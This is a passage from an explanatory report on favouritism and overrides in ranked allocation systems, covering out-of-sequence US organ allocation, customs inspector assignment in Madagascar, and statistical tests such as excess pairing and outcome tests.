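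To find out how many favours move and how many disappear when an office abolishes overrides, researchers would have to count favours at all four points before and after the change. None of these studies did that. It seems unlikely that every favour would move. A caseworker who writes "exceptional need" in a log commits to very little, but one who falsely ticks the illness box makes a statement that a doctor's letter could disprove. Some caseworkers who would write the log entry would be too frightened or too honest to tick the box.

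Colombia's experience also suggests that displacement depends on what people know about the scoring. The jump at the threshold appeared only some time after the government introduced the score. The city might prevent many favours by keeping its formula secret and checking medical claims against hospital records. It would have more trouble where the data depend on judgement, as with Islington's welfare points, because an exaggerated assessment isn't plainly false.

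Automation moves power over the rules from many officials to a few programmers, which is a common worry because the programmers' decisions affect far more people. But the officials can still change the data. Suppose 40 caseworkers each look after 100 applicants, and two analysts maintain the formula. If the city abolishes overrides, all 40 caseworkers can still alter an applicant's data, one file at a time. Only the two analysts can change the formula, but any change applies to all 4,000 applicants.

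Because a rule affects many people, it is a clumsy way to help one person. More points for overcrowding would lift Vera past Daniel, but anyone in an overcrowded home who was already ahead of her would stay ahead. To help her alone, the analyst would need a rule that fits almost nobody else. Grok's February instruction was this narrow, since it named the people it protected. Anyone who read such a rule would find it suspicious, so it is safest for the analyst in a system where nobody else can read the rules.

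A broad change is better suited to favouring a group, such as the residents of a councillor's district. It can be hard to call this favouritism if the people who make the change have the authority to do so, but it may harm everyone else on the list much more than a single override would.

Abolishing overrides also removes a useful record of when a person intervened in a case and, often, who it was. Washington's inspector general could compare the requests that Henderson granted with those she refused because they had all come to her. A false answer on a form, by contrast, looks just like a true one. Berg and colleagues could study the loan officers only because the bank's system had stored every attempt, and in Colombia the scores showed that manipulation had happened but not in whose file. Abolishing overrides could therefore leave the city with fewer favours but make the remaining ones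 harder to catch.

Honest exceptions would also disappear, which probably matters most to people without connections. If Vera's father really is coming home in a wheelchair, an official exception may be her only chance, while the director's niece has other options. The deaf mother was never likely to have the deputy mayor call on her behalf, but under Henderson she could at least submit a request, even though it failed.

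## What happened when overrides became routine in US organ allocation?

The organisations that distribute donated organs in the United States used to override the computer's ranking of patients in 1 or 2% of cases, but by 2024 they did so in nearly one in five. They said they were saving organs that would otherwise go to waste, and sometimes they probably were. But many of the kidneys were of good quality, and the patients who received them were more likely to have private insurance and a college degree. Researchers have found no clear evidence that the overrides reduced waste.

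Henderson's transfers in Washington were few enough for an inspector to examine one by one. There were thousands of organ overrides a year, and most left a computer record, so researchers could look for patterns that would not be visible in a single file.

### The match run

Fifty-five nonprofit groups called organ procurement organisations work under government contracts to recover organs from people who have died and find patients to receive them. When an organ becomes available, an algorithm finds compatible patients and ranks them in a list called the match run, giving priority to people who are sicker, have waited longer or are nearby. For kidneys, a patient's place depends mainly on waiting time, although children and people whose immune systems would reject most kidneys also get priority.

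The procurement organisation is supposed to offer the organ to the first patient's doctor, then to the second's, and so on until one accepts. Doctors often refuse, for example because the donor was too old or the organ is the wrong size.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the national allocation rules, calls an override of the match run "allocation out of sequence". Staff who skip a patient enter a bypass code to explain why. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* lists five codes that can indicate an override. Code 863 means that staff made no offer because they were trying to place the organ quickly, and code 799 means "other", with space for a note.

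Most overrides are open offers, in which an official at the procurement organisation picks a hospital and lets its doctors give the organ to any of their patients. The official may not know who will get the organ when choosing the hospital, and other hospitals may never learn that the organ existed.

Marcus Edsall-Parr, a 15-year-old who had spent nearly a decade on the waiting list, was passed over for a kidney this way in 2024. His case was reported in a New York Times investigation, also published in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025). LifeGift, a Texas procurement organisation, had sent the kidney to an Illinois hospital for a patient who needed several organs. When that operation did not go ahead, the rules required LifeGift to offer the kidney to Marcus, who was first on the list. LifeGift instead gave the hospital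 an open offer, and the kidney went to a man 3,557 places lower.

The kidney had been outside the donor's body for 10 hours, and a kidney can last up to 48 hours on a pump. LifeGift's chief executive said the organization had acted in good faith and never intended to bypass Marcus. The Times reported no connection between LifeGift and the man who got the kidney. It may have been easier to leave the kidney where it was.

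### From last resort to one in five

The share of organs allocated out of sequence rose from about 1% in 2019 to about 18% in 2024, according to *AOOS Workgroup Update* by Wilkerson (2025), who chairs the group that OPTN set up to deal with the problem. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) puts the 2024 figure for kidneys alone at 22.6%.

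Estimates vary because researchers count different codes. Yu and colleagues also searched the notes staff typed under "other" for terms such as "open offer" and "aggressive", and found more than a million skipped offers that way. They may still have missed some overrides, because in one type of open offer, hospitals record skipped patients as refusals.

The increase followed a change in how the government judged procurement organisations. In 2020, Congress criticised them for wasting too many organs. Regulators decided to grade them on their donation and transplantation rates, and to drop the lowest performers from 2026. The organisations responded by recovering more organs from older and sicker donors, whose organs are harder to place. In March 2021, a new allocation policy opened each kidney to patients across a wider area, which increased the number of offers staff had to make.

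Hospitals, by contrast, have a reason to turn down risky organs, because regulators and insurers look at how many of a hospital's patients survive for a year after a transplant.

Open offers also save money. Procurement organisations receive a set fee for each organ, so they keep more of it if they spend less time finding a recipient. In South Carolina, three former employees told the Times that their organisation had phased out its allocation team and given the work to staff who already managed donors. They said that staff who were too busy were supposed to call doctors on a spreadsheet of preferred phone numbers. The organisation's chief executive said staff used the spreadsheet only when an organ was at risk of going to waste.

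Some organisations also set deadlines after which staff had to stop following the list. Mid-America Transplant, in St. Louis, required an open offer once a kidney had been outside the body for 12 hours, then cut the limit to eight hours and then six. Its chief executive blamed new rules that required offers to patients nationwide. Incentives like these could make overrides common even if nobody wanted to help a particular patient or hospital.

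### Two kidneys from one donor

Procurement organisations say they depart from the waiting list order for hard-to-place organs. This claim is difficult to check because the usual measures of organ quality miss things a surgeon would notice. Yu and colleagues got round this by using the fact that most donors give two kidneys.

Suppose a donor's kidneys go to the 30th and 150th patients on the match run, and the first bypass code appears at number 100. Staff followed the list to place the first kidney, then departed from it to place the second. Both kidneys came from the same donor, so general concerns about the donor's age or medical history can't easily explain why staff treated them differently.

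The study covers 15,602 kidneys from 8,544 donors between 2020 and 2024, each with at least one kidney transplanted out of sequence. For 2,745 donors, both kidneys went out of sequence, and another 1,486 provided only one transplanted kidney. For the remaining 4,313, one kidney was transplanted in sequence and the other out of sequence.

Over time, staff left the list much earlier. The median position of the first bypass code fell from 466 in 2020 to 29 in 2024 across all out-of-sequence kidneys, and from 393 to 28 in split pairs. A common definition of a hard-to-place kidney requires about 100 refusals, but in 2024 staff left the list before position 100 for at least three quarters of the split pairs. The number of split pairs rose from 97 to 1,698 a year, and by 2024 every procurement organisation in the study had at least one.

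The two groups of recipients also differed.

| Recipients in split pairs | Kidney placed in sequence | Kidney placed out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| College degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Transplant before any dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median years on dialysis, among the others | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Median age | 57 | 60 |

Some of these gaps would exist even if staff always followed the list. The in-sequence kidney typically went to the ninth patient on the match run, and people near the top have usually waited longest. If the second kidney had gone to the 40th patient in strict order, that person would probably also have spent less time on dialysis than the ninth. Insurance and education play no part in the ranking, but they may be associated with getting onto the list early. Comparing two kidneys from one donor removes most differences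 between the organs, but it doesn't show who would have received the second kidney if staff had continued in order.

Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in survival between people who received the out-of-sequence kidney and the other recipients. After adjustment for recipients' characteristics, the death rate was 16% lower in the out-of-sequence group, but the data are consistent with anything from 30% lower to 2% higher. The results for survival of the kidney itself were similar. Giving hospitals a free choice of patient therefore brought no clear medical benefit. The out-of-sequence kidneys had spent longer in cold storage, typically 24 hours compared with 19, which may have offset any advantage from choosing healthier patients.

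Only 14% of the out-of-sequence kidneys in split pairs went to the hospital that had just accepted the donor's other kidney. If the main problem was finding a willing hospital, that was the obvious place to offer the second one. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the hospital may not have wanted to take the same risk twice. One kidney may also have had an injury or unusual anatomy, which the national data don't record. The out-of-sequence kidney came from the donor's right side in 58% of pairs, so side evidently made some difference.

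The study includes only transplanted kidneys, so it leaves out any pair where staff followed the list for both kidneys and one went to waste. The results cast doubt on the idea that poor donor quality explains the overrides, but they can't show how many of the second kidneys would have gone to waste without the overrides.

Jesse Schold, one of the co-authors, also contributed to a 2025 research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on kidney transplants nationwide. According to the summary in *Designing a Better Allocation System for ‘Out of Sequence’ Deceased Donor Organs* (Glasgow, 2025), out-of-sequence transplants rose from 2.2% of the total in 2020 to 15.7% in 2023. Their recipients tended to be older, male and privately insured, and to have had no dialysis before the transplant. The kidneys tended to be of lower quality, which supports part of the organisations' explanation.

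The evidence on race is less consistent. Glasgow reports that recipients in that study were more often of a race other than white, but Yu and colleagues found that white and Asian patients gained. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation* (Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues, 2026) found no difference by race or sex at the University of Wisconsin's hospital, and similar survival after four years. It included only 89 out-of-sequence recipients, so it could have missed a moderate difference, but its results suggest that some hospitals may use open offers more evenly than others.

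### Preferred hospitals

*Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* (Mohan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a limited number of transplant centres performed a third of all out-of-sequence kidney transplants. This could be because those centres accept kidneys that others refuse. Some staff at procurement organisations gave the Times a different explanation.

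Ten current or former employees of Lifebanc, in north-east Ohio, said it used open offers to steer organs to the Cleveland Clinic. Lifebanc allocated more than a third of its kidneys, livers, hearts and lungs out of sequence, and sent more of those to the clinic than to all other hospitals combined. The employees said this began after Lifebanc hired senior leaders from the clinic and signed a contract that paid the clinic for medical advisers.

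Lifebanc's chief executive said that procurement organisations bypass patients to reach hospitals that are more likely to accept organs. But University Hospitals, a nearby centre, accepted organs at a higher rate than the Cleveland Clinic. When reporters pointed this out, she said that Lifebanc made out-of-sequence offers to University Hospitals too. The Cleveland Clinic said it didn't control allocation.

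If the employees are right, Lifebanc favoured an institution, but that doesn't prove anyone did a patient a personal favour. The clinic would have gained transplants and revenue whichever of its patients received the organs. To help a friend, a Lifebanc official would also have needed a doctor at the clinic to choose that friend. No case like Henderson's help for a former classmate has come to light in the organ system, although the records would make one hard to find.

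The second choice, made inside the hospital, also has problems. At least 16 hospitals kept "hot lists" of patients to call when an open offer arrived. The University of Virginia's hospital said its list contained patients who had agreed to accept lower-quality organs, a reasonable criterion. Doctors elsewhere said they listed people who lived nearby or had fewer complications. Choosing healthier patients helps a hospital's survival figures. The Times found that about 80% of donated hearts in recent years went to patients sick enough to be in hospital, but when officials skipped the list, the share was below 40%.

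Choosing a healthier patient for a medically complex organ can also be sensible. *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant* (Halpern, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that out-of-sequence allocation is associated with medically complex lungs going to less seriously ill patients. The question is whether doctors would choose the same patient if the choice didn't affect the hospital's ratings.

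Hospitals can also pass over their own patients without an open offer. Gupta, Huang and Martin (2026), in *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions*, examined 27,793 kidney transplants from 2015 to 2018, after excluding open offers and cases with an obvious medical reason. They looked for hospitals that accepted a kidney for one patient before, or at the same moment as, refusing it for at least four of their own higher-ranked patients. The chosen patients had waited 2.2 years on average, compared with 2.6 for other recipients, with no significant gain in survival. The skipped patients also waited longer for their first offer. The official override rate misses these cases because the procurement organisation enters no bypass code for them.

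### False reasons and closed reviews

When overrides were rare, a committee examined each one. Its members were mostly transplant doctors and procurement officials, so they were reviewing people in their own field. As overrides became more common, the committee could no longer examine each case closely. It closed more than 99.5% of cases without action, usually after concluding that the organ had been at risk of going to waste. In five years it never imposed a sanction stronger than the mildest one, a notice of noncompliance.

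The records were often poor. Current or former employees at 14 procurement organisations told the Times that some organisations obscured their open offers. Many said they phoned doctors directly, so the central computer system held no details of the offer. Others said they always entered "time constraints" as the reason for skipping patients, even when it was false. Several recorded an open offer only if it succeeded, which made open offers look more effective than they were.

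A false reason doesn't show favouritism, since an overworked employee might type "time constraints" just to finish the form quickly. But if everybody gives the same reason, it is as little use to the committee as "exceptional need" in the city's log.

### Did the overrides save organs?

One argument for overriding the list is that an organ deteriorates while staff wait for answers, and hundreds of refusals can use up the time in which a kidney is fit to transplant. Guan, Studnia and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys*, studied 51,320 kidneys recovered in 2022 and 2023, of which 27.5% went unused. For an elderly patient who is unlikely to get another offer, even a poor kidney can mean valuable time off dialysis.

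Guan and colleagues tested whether staff were overriding the list for the kidneys most likely to go unused. They trained a model to predict whether a donor's kidneys would go unused, based on the donor's medical history and any refusals received by the time surgeons stopped the donor's blood flow, and tested it on donors from the second half of 2023. The average predicted risk was 22% for donors whose kidneys went in sequence, 40% for donors with at least one out-of-sequence kidney, and 72% for donors whose kidneys went unused.

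So staff tended to choose kidneys that were harder to place. The 40% figure may understate the risk, because the model learned from actual outcomes, and a kidney that was used only because of an override still counted as used. But the figure is an average, and the overrides also included many kidneys that should have been easy to place. Mohan and colleagues found that 41% of out-of-sequence kidneys were in the better half of the official quality index.

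The proportion of kidneys discarded rose as overrides became common. *Health Equity*, a summary of the *JAMA Internal Medicine* letter by the law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman, reports a 6.8% rise between 2020 and 2023, while out-of-sequence transplants went from 342 to 2,927. If overrides were saving many organs, we might expect the proportion discarded to fall. Mohan and colleagues found no appreciable effect on the share of kidneys used.

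National discard rates are weaker evidence against overrides than they look, because procurement organisations were recovering more difficult organs at the same time. Suppose they recover 1,000 kidneys one year and 200 are discarded. The next year they add 200 kidneys from older donors, of which 120 would be discarded if staff always followed the list. Overrides save 30 of those 120, but the share of all kidneys discarded still rises from 20% to about 24%. National discard rates therefore can't prove that overrides saved no organs, though the people who skipped patients have not shown that overrides saved many.

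The harm to the skipped patients is also uncertain. The Times found that over five years, more than 1,200 people died after officials skipped them when they were near the top of a list. Some of their doctors would have refused the organ anyway.

### The federal response

On 21 February 2025, the US health secretary ordered OPTN to plan how to bring allocation back into line with its rules. The directive called for an audit of the "other" code, a clear definition of an offer, a plan to enforce the rules and a public tool showing how often patients lost access to organs they had matched with.

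In OPTN's reply, the leaders of its operations and safety committee defended overrides as an attempt to reduce waste within a system that couldn't cope with increasingly complex donors. They cited research by Adler and colleagues, which found that the procurement organisations with the most overrides also handled more low-quality kidneys. They added that any audit would be difficult because staff have 30 days to complete the record of a match run, so its timestamps don't reliably show when staff decided to skip someone.

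Many in the field had assumed that a federal rule against wasting organs allowed these overrides. The health department told OPTN that the rule gives this power to transplant centres, and only for organs that would otherwise go to waste, and that it does not authorise procurement organisations to make out-of-sequence offers. On that reading, the rules did not allow thousands of the overrides, whatever the motive.

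In August 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2025) launched a public dashboard of possible out-of-sequence cases, broken down by organisation and period. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which oversees OPTN, also began producing internal compliance reports on all 55 procurement organisations.

Overrides then became less common, with the share of transplanted kidneys allocated out of sequence falling from 20.2% in the year to October 2024 to 16.8% in the year to October 2025, according to He, Thomas and Reed (2026) in *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*. They describe a notable turning point after the federal action of August 2025, so the second year's average mostly reflects the months before that action.

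Hospitals transplanted 69.7% of recovered kidneys in the first year and 72.0% in the second, so the fall in overrides didn't coincide with more waste. Overrides became less common for every quality group except the worst, where they stayed at about 30%. We would expect roughly this pattern if staff had stopped overriding the list for kidneys that didn't need an override.

Other changes could explain some of this. Procurement organisations recovered about 1,200 fewer kidneys in the second year, and may have passed over more of the lowest-quality ones. OPTN also removed the donor's race and hepatitis C status from its quality index at the start of that year, which changed the order in which staff offered some kidneys. He and colleagues, one of whom sits on OPTN's board, say they can't separate these effects.

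Schold has warned that a loss of trust in the list could make people less willing to donate. Donations from deceased donors fell in 2025 for the first time in more than ten years, but the evidence doesn't link the fall to skipped patients. The Independent's *Less-than-perfect organs for transplant list recipients is Medicare’s latest proposal* and HealthDay's *New Federal Plan Aims to Use More Donor Organs, Improve Transplant Safety* (2026) both describe a different scandal, in which patients showed signs of life before surgeons were due to remove their organs. Staff stopped those procedures, but thousands of people took their names off donor lists.

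The pressure that encouraged overrides remains. In January 2026, the agency that runs Medicare proposed new requirements for procurement organisations to track and use organs from older or sicker donors. Its officials didn't answer questions about whether the hospitals that refuse such organs would face similar requirements.

OPTN's workgroup has drafted a separate, faster procedure for kidneys that are hard to place. According to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026), federal officials and OPTN's board were reviewing the draft in January 2026, before public comment. A written procedure could set a single rule for when to depart from the list, replacing thousands of individual decisions.

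The effect of that rule will depend largely on how it identifies a hard-to-place kidney. Guan and colleagues describe earlier proposals that would have relied on the official quality index, which leaves out refusals and biopsy results. A previous attempt to speed up offers using that index did not increase the number of kidneys used. Their own model gave considerable weight to the number of hospitals that had refused a kidney for more than five patients at once. This may identify difficult kidneys sooner, but a hospital hoping for an open offer could have a reason to refuse at first. If the faster procedure still lets the hospital pick any patient, the rule will govern only when staff may leave the list, and the hospital will still choose who benefits.

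## How can favouritism be told apart from honest correction?

Statistics can show that an official's overrides keep helping the same people, but they can rarely prove that a particular override was a favour. Honest corrections can produce the same pattern, so an office has to rule out innocent explanations before it accuses anyone.

The raw override rate is a poor guide to favouritism, just as it is to the quality of decisions. Suppose two caseworkers each handle 400 cases and override 20 of them, a rate of 5%. One corrects 20 wrong scores, while the other corrects 10 and does 10 favours. A high rate can also have innocent causes. Parajuli and colleagues point out that kidneys go out of sequence for many reasons, so we can't tell from that label alone what kind of kidney it was. It is more useful to ask who benefited, whether similar people got the same treatment, and what happened to the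 beneficiaries afterwards.

### When the same names keep appearing

If an official is doing favours for someone, that person or their agent should appear among the official's overrides more often than chance would explain. This is called excess pairing.

Suppose a national housing agency has 100 officers, and 200 agents file applications for clients. One officer makes 50 overrides, and 12 of them help clients of an agent who files 4% of all applications. If the agent made no difference, we would expect only 2 of the 50 overrides (4%) to help that agent's clients.

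The chance that exactly *k* of the 50 overrides help this agent's clients is C(50, *k*) × 0.04ᵏ × 0.96⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* cases out of 50. Adding up the results for *k* from 12 to 50 gives the probability of 12 or more by chance alone, which is about 5 in 10 million.

The agency must also consider how many pairs it searched. With 100 officers and 200 agents there are 20,000 pairs, so a threshold that an innocent pair has a 1% chance of crossing would flag about 200 innocent pairs. A stricter threshold would remove most of these false alarms, and this officer would still stand out, because there is only about a 1% chance of finding a pair this extreme among 20,000 innocent pairs with the same numbers. But a strict threshold misses small-scale favouritism. An innocent officer would make four or more overrides for this agent's clients about 14% of the time,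 so an officer with four would look ordinary even if all four were favours.

The officer with 12 overrides that helped one agent's clients may still be innocent, because the agent may specialise in hardship cases. Suppose the agent files only 4% of all applications but 25% of those with a serious need that the formula leaves out. Those are the cases that deserve overrides, so we should expect about 12 of the officer's 50 overrides to help this agent's clients. The agency could check the overrides of other officers who handle similar cases. The specialism explains the pattern if about a quarter of those overrides also help the agent's clients, but not if only 4% do.

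The calculation also treats the 50 overrides as independent. If the agent filed four applications for one family and the same illness justified all four overrides, the agency should probably count them as one.

### Customs inspectors in Madagascar

Having a computer assign cases at random makes it easier to work out how often two people would meet by chance. Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) used this in *Corruption in Customs* to look for corruption at Toamasina, Madagascar's main port.

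Importers there use brokers, who file a declaration of each shipment's contents and value. An inspector checks the declaration and sets the tax. According to the working-paper version, *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021), the computer was supposed to give each new declaration to the inspector on duty with the fewest waiting. A fast inspector would get more declarations than a slow one, but she should handle about the same share of every broker's declarations. The port manager could override an assignment, officially to cover for absent inspectors, and did so for 6% of declarations.

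For each half-year, the researchers compared an inspector's share of a broker's declarations with her share of all declarations. Suppose she handled 6% of all declarations. Brokers filed 173 declarations each on average, so she should have received about 10 from a typical broker. If she received 40, her share of that broker's declarations would be about 17 percentage points above her share of all declarations.

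Some gaps arise by chance, and nobody knows exactly how productive each inspector is. The researchers therefore simulated 10,000 random assignments for each of 1,000 plausible sets of productivity figures. They flagged a pair only if its real number of declarations was higher than in 99% of the random assignments for at least 99% of the sets of productivity figures.

Flagged pairs of brokers and inspectors accounted for about 10% of declarations between January 2015 and November 2017. A statistical model that allowed for the day of the week gave almost the same figure. The researchers also ran the test on declarations that owed no tax or that inspectors didn't check, where a broker has little reason to want a particular inspector. Flagged pairs accounted for at most 1% of these.

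Chalendard and colleagues found that goods in the suspicious declarations tended to carry higher taxes and that brokers tended to declare unusually low prices for them. Inspectors nevertheless gave these declarations less scrutiny. For every 10 percentage points of excess pairing, they cleared a declaration about four hours faster and were 2.8 percentage points less likely to record fraud, compared with an average fraud rate of 8%.

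The main pattern remained after the researchers allowed for the possibility that the inspectors knew these brokers well, were too busy to look closely, or specialised in certain goods. They never saw anyone pay a bribe, but when they showed the port manager their early results, he acknowledged that manipulation was common.

They estimate that without the corruption, the suspicious declarations would have raised 26% more tax, or nearly $3,000 more per declaration. The total loss was about 3% of all the tax collected at the port. In a typical half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55% of the loss.

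The port manager's overrides added to the excess pairing, but most of it was already present in the computer's initial assignments. IT staff seem to have altered those assignments. An outside auditor noticed that they were using a powerful administrator account several times a day, when it is normally needed only a few times a year. An office that monitored only the port manager's overrides would have missed most of the manipulation.

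### What happened when a third party assigned the inspectors

After seeing the early results, the head of customs suspended the head of the IT department and punished some inspectors. In November 2017, customs handed the job of assigning inspectors to GasyNet, an outside contractor that already analysed risks for it. GasyNet used its own software to assign declarations at random, and excess pairing fell almost to zero.

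The problem returned about four months later. IT staff had found a way to switch off the automatic message that notified GasyNet of each new declaration. GasyNet never assigned inspectors to the 1,275 declarations, about 7% of 17,736, that brokers filed while the message was off. Some honest brokers probably filed during those periods too, but more than a third of these declarations went to inspectors who were handling too many of that broker's declarations.

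GasyNet identified the missing declarations by comparing its own daily list with the list of declarations that customs had cleared. The declarations that GasyNet itself had assigned showed hardly any excess pairing, and the little they showed had no link to signs of tax evasion. This is good evidence that the test was detecting deliberate manipulation and not a quirk of the port.

The reform had less effect on tax revenue. Chalendard and colleagues estimate that the port would have collected 2.6% more during this period without the new manipulation, which is close to the original 3%. They call these estimates crude. Customs eventually stopped the manipulation with the help of better IT systems.

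Excess pairing can detect corruption only when some officials are more corrupt than others. If every inspector in Toamasina had taken bribes on the same terms, brokers wouldn't have needed to choose between them, and the assignments would have looked random.

### Comparing people in the same position

Without random assignment to show who should get an override, a housing office can look for people whose cases were nearly identical to the beneficiary's. If the caseworker moved Vera up because her father was coming home in a wheelchair, the office can check whether the caseworker also moved up other applicants with a relative in the same condition. The study of paired kidneys used the same idea, comparing two kidneys from one donor.

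The comparison works only if the files contain everything that could properly have influenced the decision. A doctor may have phoned the caseworker about Vera's father and said he would die without a ground-floor flat. If nobody wrote that down, Vera's file will look the same as a stranger's, even though her case was stronger. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes this as omitted-variable bias, a well-known weakness of comparing how often different groups get a favourable decision.

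Taking account of more facts can hide a favour if the caseworker influenced those facts. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) warns that controlling for too much can distort the result. Suppose the office compares Vera only with applicants whom the caseworker rated as having an "exceptional need", and finds that the caseworker moved all of them up. Vera would seem to have had no special treatment, but if the favour was the rating itself, the office has compared her with the wrong people. It should use facts that the caseworker had no control over, such as hospital records.

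National transplant data don't record whether a hospital had a medical reason to pass over its own higher-ranked patients, so Gupta and colleagues relied on the timing of acceptances and refusals. A hospital that refuses a kidney for several patients at once while accepting it for another has probably already chosen who will get it. The researchers reran their analysis with stricter and looser definitions, and without patients for whom the hospital had recorded illness or another specific reason. Gupta and colleagues treat such deliberate choices as clinical judgement. The timing can show that a choice was probably deliberate, but not whether a doctor had a worse motive.

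### Checking how the beneficiaries turned out

The economist Gary Becker proposed judging decisions by their results, known as the outcome test. Suppose a university admits everyone who scores at least 60 in an entrance test, and staff can override a rejection. The university can compare students admitted through an override with those who scored 60 or 61. If the override students fail their exams more often, staff are letting in weaker students, whether through favouritism or bad judgement.

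This comparison assumes that the university can identify the people who only just got in. Averages over everyone admitted can be very misleading. Suppose a loan officer approves loans to strangers only if they have at least a 90% chance of repaying, but approves loans to friends who have at least a 70% chance. She approves ten strangers, each with a 91% chance. She also approves ten friends, of whom eight are well off and have a 98% chance, and two have a 70% chance. Her friends therefore repay 92.4% of the time on average, compared with 91% for the strangers. Judging by these averages, she seems to have held her friends to a higher standard, although she was more lenient with them.

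Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. The average includes people who would have qualified under any standard, while the favouritism affects only the weakest people she accepted. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, analysed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that this could make the outcome test misleading in practice. They developed a test that estimates the standard applied to each group together with the spread of risk within that group.

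Ranked lists offer another partial solution, because an analyst can compare neighbours. If the person in fourth place regularly does worse than the person in fifth, whoever ranked them may have been biased. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021) explains that this works better with more candidates, because neighbours are then more alike. A bias smaller than the usual gap between neighbours can go unnoticed. If candidates' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, that gap is about 10 percentage points in a list of nine, but only 1 point in a list of 99.

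Corrupt officials can do well on simple measures of success. In Toamasina, the inspectors with the most excess pairing collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues. The World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs* notes that they looked like top performers because the manipulation sent them the most valuable shipments. When Chalendard and colleagues compared only shipments that should have produced more than $20,000 in tax, these inspectors collected substantially less than the others. A patron can also keep helping after the decision. For example, a loan officer might quietly extend a friend's deadlines so that the friend never defaults.

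Even a perfect outcome test could not tell favouritism from honest correction in a school lottery, because a lottery is not meant to pick the children who will do best. A child whose parents got her into Capitol Hill Montessori through the chancellor may thrive there, but so might almost any child on the waiting list, and there is no correct result to compare with hers. An official could sell every place and still pass the test if all the buyers' children did well.

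Queues have the same difficulty. Daniel's claim to the flat rests on his illness and nine years of waiting, not on being a better tenant than Vera. If Vera pays her rent and looks after the place, that doesn't show whether she should have come first. Bail is different because the judges were supposed to predict misconduct. For a queue, an office can check whether the need was real and whether others with the same need got the same help.

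Excess pairing is a very strong test for tampering with a lottery draw. The rules fix each family's chance of winning, so we know how often the children of school staff should win, after allowing for any priority the rules give them.

### What a working monitor measures

The US government now monitors overrides in organ allocation every month. HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* uses a hypothetical procurement organisation, OPO-X, to show what each real organisation's report contains.

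| What the report measures | What it helps to check |
|---|---|
| Override rate for each organ, over time and against other organisations | Is this organisation unusual? |
| Reason codes that staff used | Do they rely on one explanation? |
| Share of overrides that each hospital received | Do the same hospitals keep benefiting? |
| Hospitals that received an offer before the first override | Did staff try the list first? |
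| List positions of the first skipped patient and of the patient who accepted | How early did staff leave the list, and how far down did the organ go? |
| Quality of the kidneys | Were they really hard to place? |
| Unused organs and number of donors | Did overrides coincide with less waste? |
| How readily nearby hospitals accept organs | Is there an innocent reason to prefer one of them? |

OPO-X allocated 856 organs in a year, 156 of them (18.2%) out of sequence. This override rate was slightly above the median of 15.5% and ranked 21st out of 55, so it would hardly attract attention on its own.

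One hospital received 6.4% of the organs allocated by override (about 10 of 156) but only 2.7% of all organs (about 23 of 856). If the overrides had fallen at random among the 856 allocations, we would expect about four of this hospital's 23 organs to be overrides. The chance of 10 or more would be about 4 in 1,000.

The report lists the hospitals that received the most overrides, and among 50 hospitals, luck could produce a gap this large as often as one time in five. The gap would be suspicious if someone had picked the hospital in advance. The hospital may also accept difficult organs that others refuse. An investigator should check its acceptance record and the quality of the organs before suspecting a special relationship.

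The report is less useful for judging whether overrides saved organs. Hospitals transplanted at least 154 of OPO-X's 156 overridden organs, but the data exclude organs that no hospital accepted, so any overrides that failed in that way aren't counted.

The measures also couldn't show that a doctor at a transplant centre was helping a friend, because the report doesn't include the characteristics of the patients who benefited. They could help to show that an organisation was steering organs to one centre, but the report doesn't break the overrides down by employee, so it can't be used to check whether one official's overrides benefited one hospital more often than expected.

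### False reasons, missing records and small numbers

All these checks depend on records that the people under suspicion often write. OPTN (2025), in a letter to HRSA, described problems with the four override codes that staff enter by hand. Staff use "other" inconsistently. Two more codes require a written justification, which is hard to analyse in bulk, and staff sometimes choose the code for expedited placement when another would fit better.

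HRSA (2025) had told OPTN to take account of research that also draws on staff's notes, as the paired-kidney study did. Another such study, *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition*, found 122 kidney transplants in 2021 where the notes clearly described an override but staff had not used a proper override code. By 2023 there were 430, or 12% of all out-of-sequence kidney transplants, and five organisations accounted for 66% of them.

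Poor training could explain that concentration as easily as concealment could. A word search also detects only employees who describe what they did. OPTN counted every use of "other", which avoids this problem but may include cases that weren't overrides. Neither method can detect an employee who picks a standard code and gives a plausible false reason. HRSA's *Staying Compliant* tells organisations to use codes accurately and only when justified, but a monitor can check this only by comparing the codes with other evidence.

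Missing records also make favouritism harder to identify. OPTN admitted that it could not capture every override, partly because attention had focused on organs that hospitals transplanted. In Toamasina, the computer didn't log which inspectors were connected or exactly when it assigned each declaration, so Chalendard and colleagues could identify suspicious pairs but not which of a pair's declarations someone had tampered with. In the transplant data that Gupta and colleagues used, the hospital's notification time was missing in 67% of cases. An investigator may do better with a second list that the suspects don't control, such as the one GasyNet compared with the customs records.

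Finally, many officials make too few overrides for any of these tests. Suppose a caseworker makes five in a year, and two help clients of an agent who files 4% of applications. That is ten times the expected share, but chance alone would produce two or more about 1.5% of the time, or for one or two in every 100 honest caseworkers. The office could combine several years of data, but the caseworker may have moved on by then, and a single favour to a cousin would still not show up as an excess pair.

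HRSA keeps the real compliance reports private because an organisation may handle only one liver in a month, and publishing its figures could identify the donor or the patient. Researchers and journalists therefore can't check for themselves whether a particular organisation favours a particular hospital.

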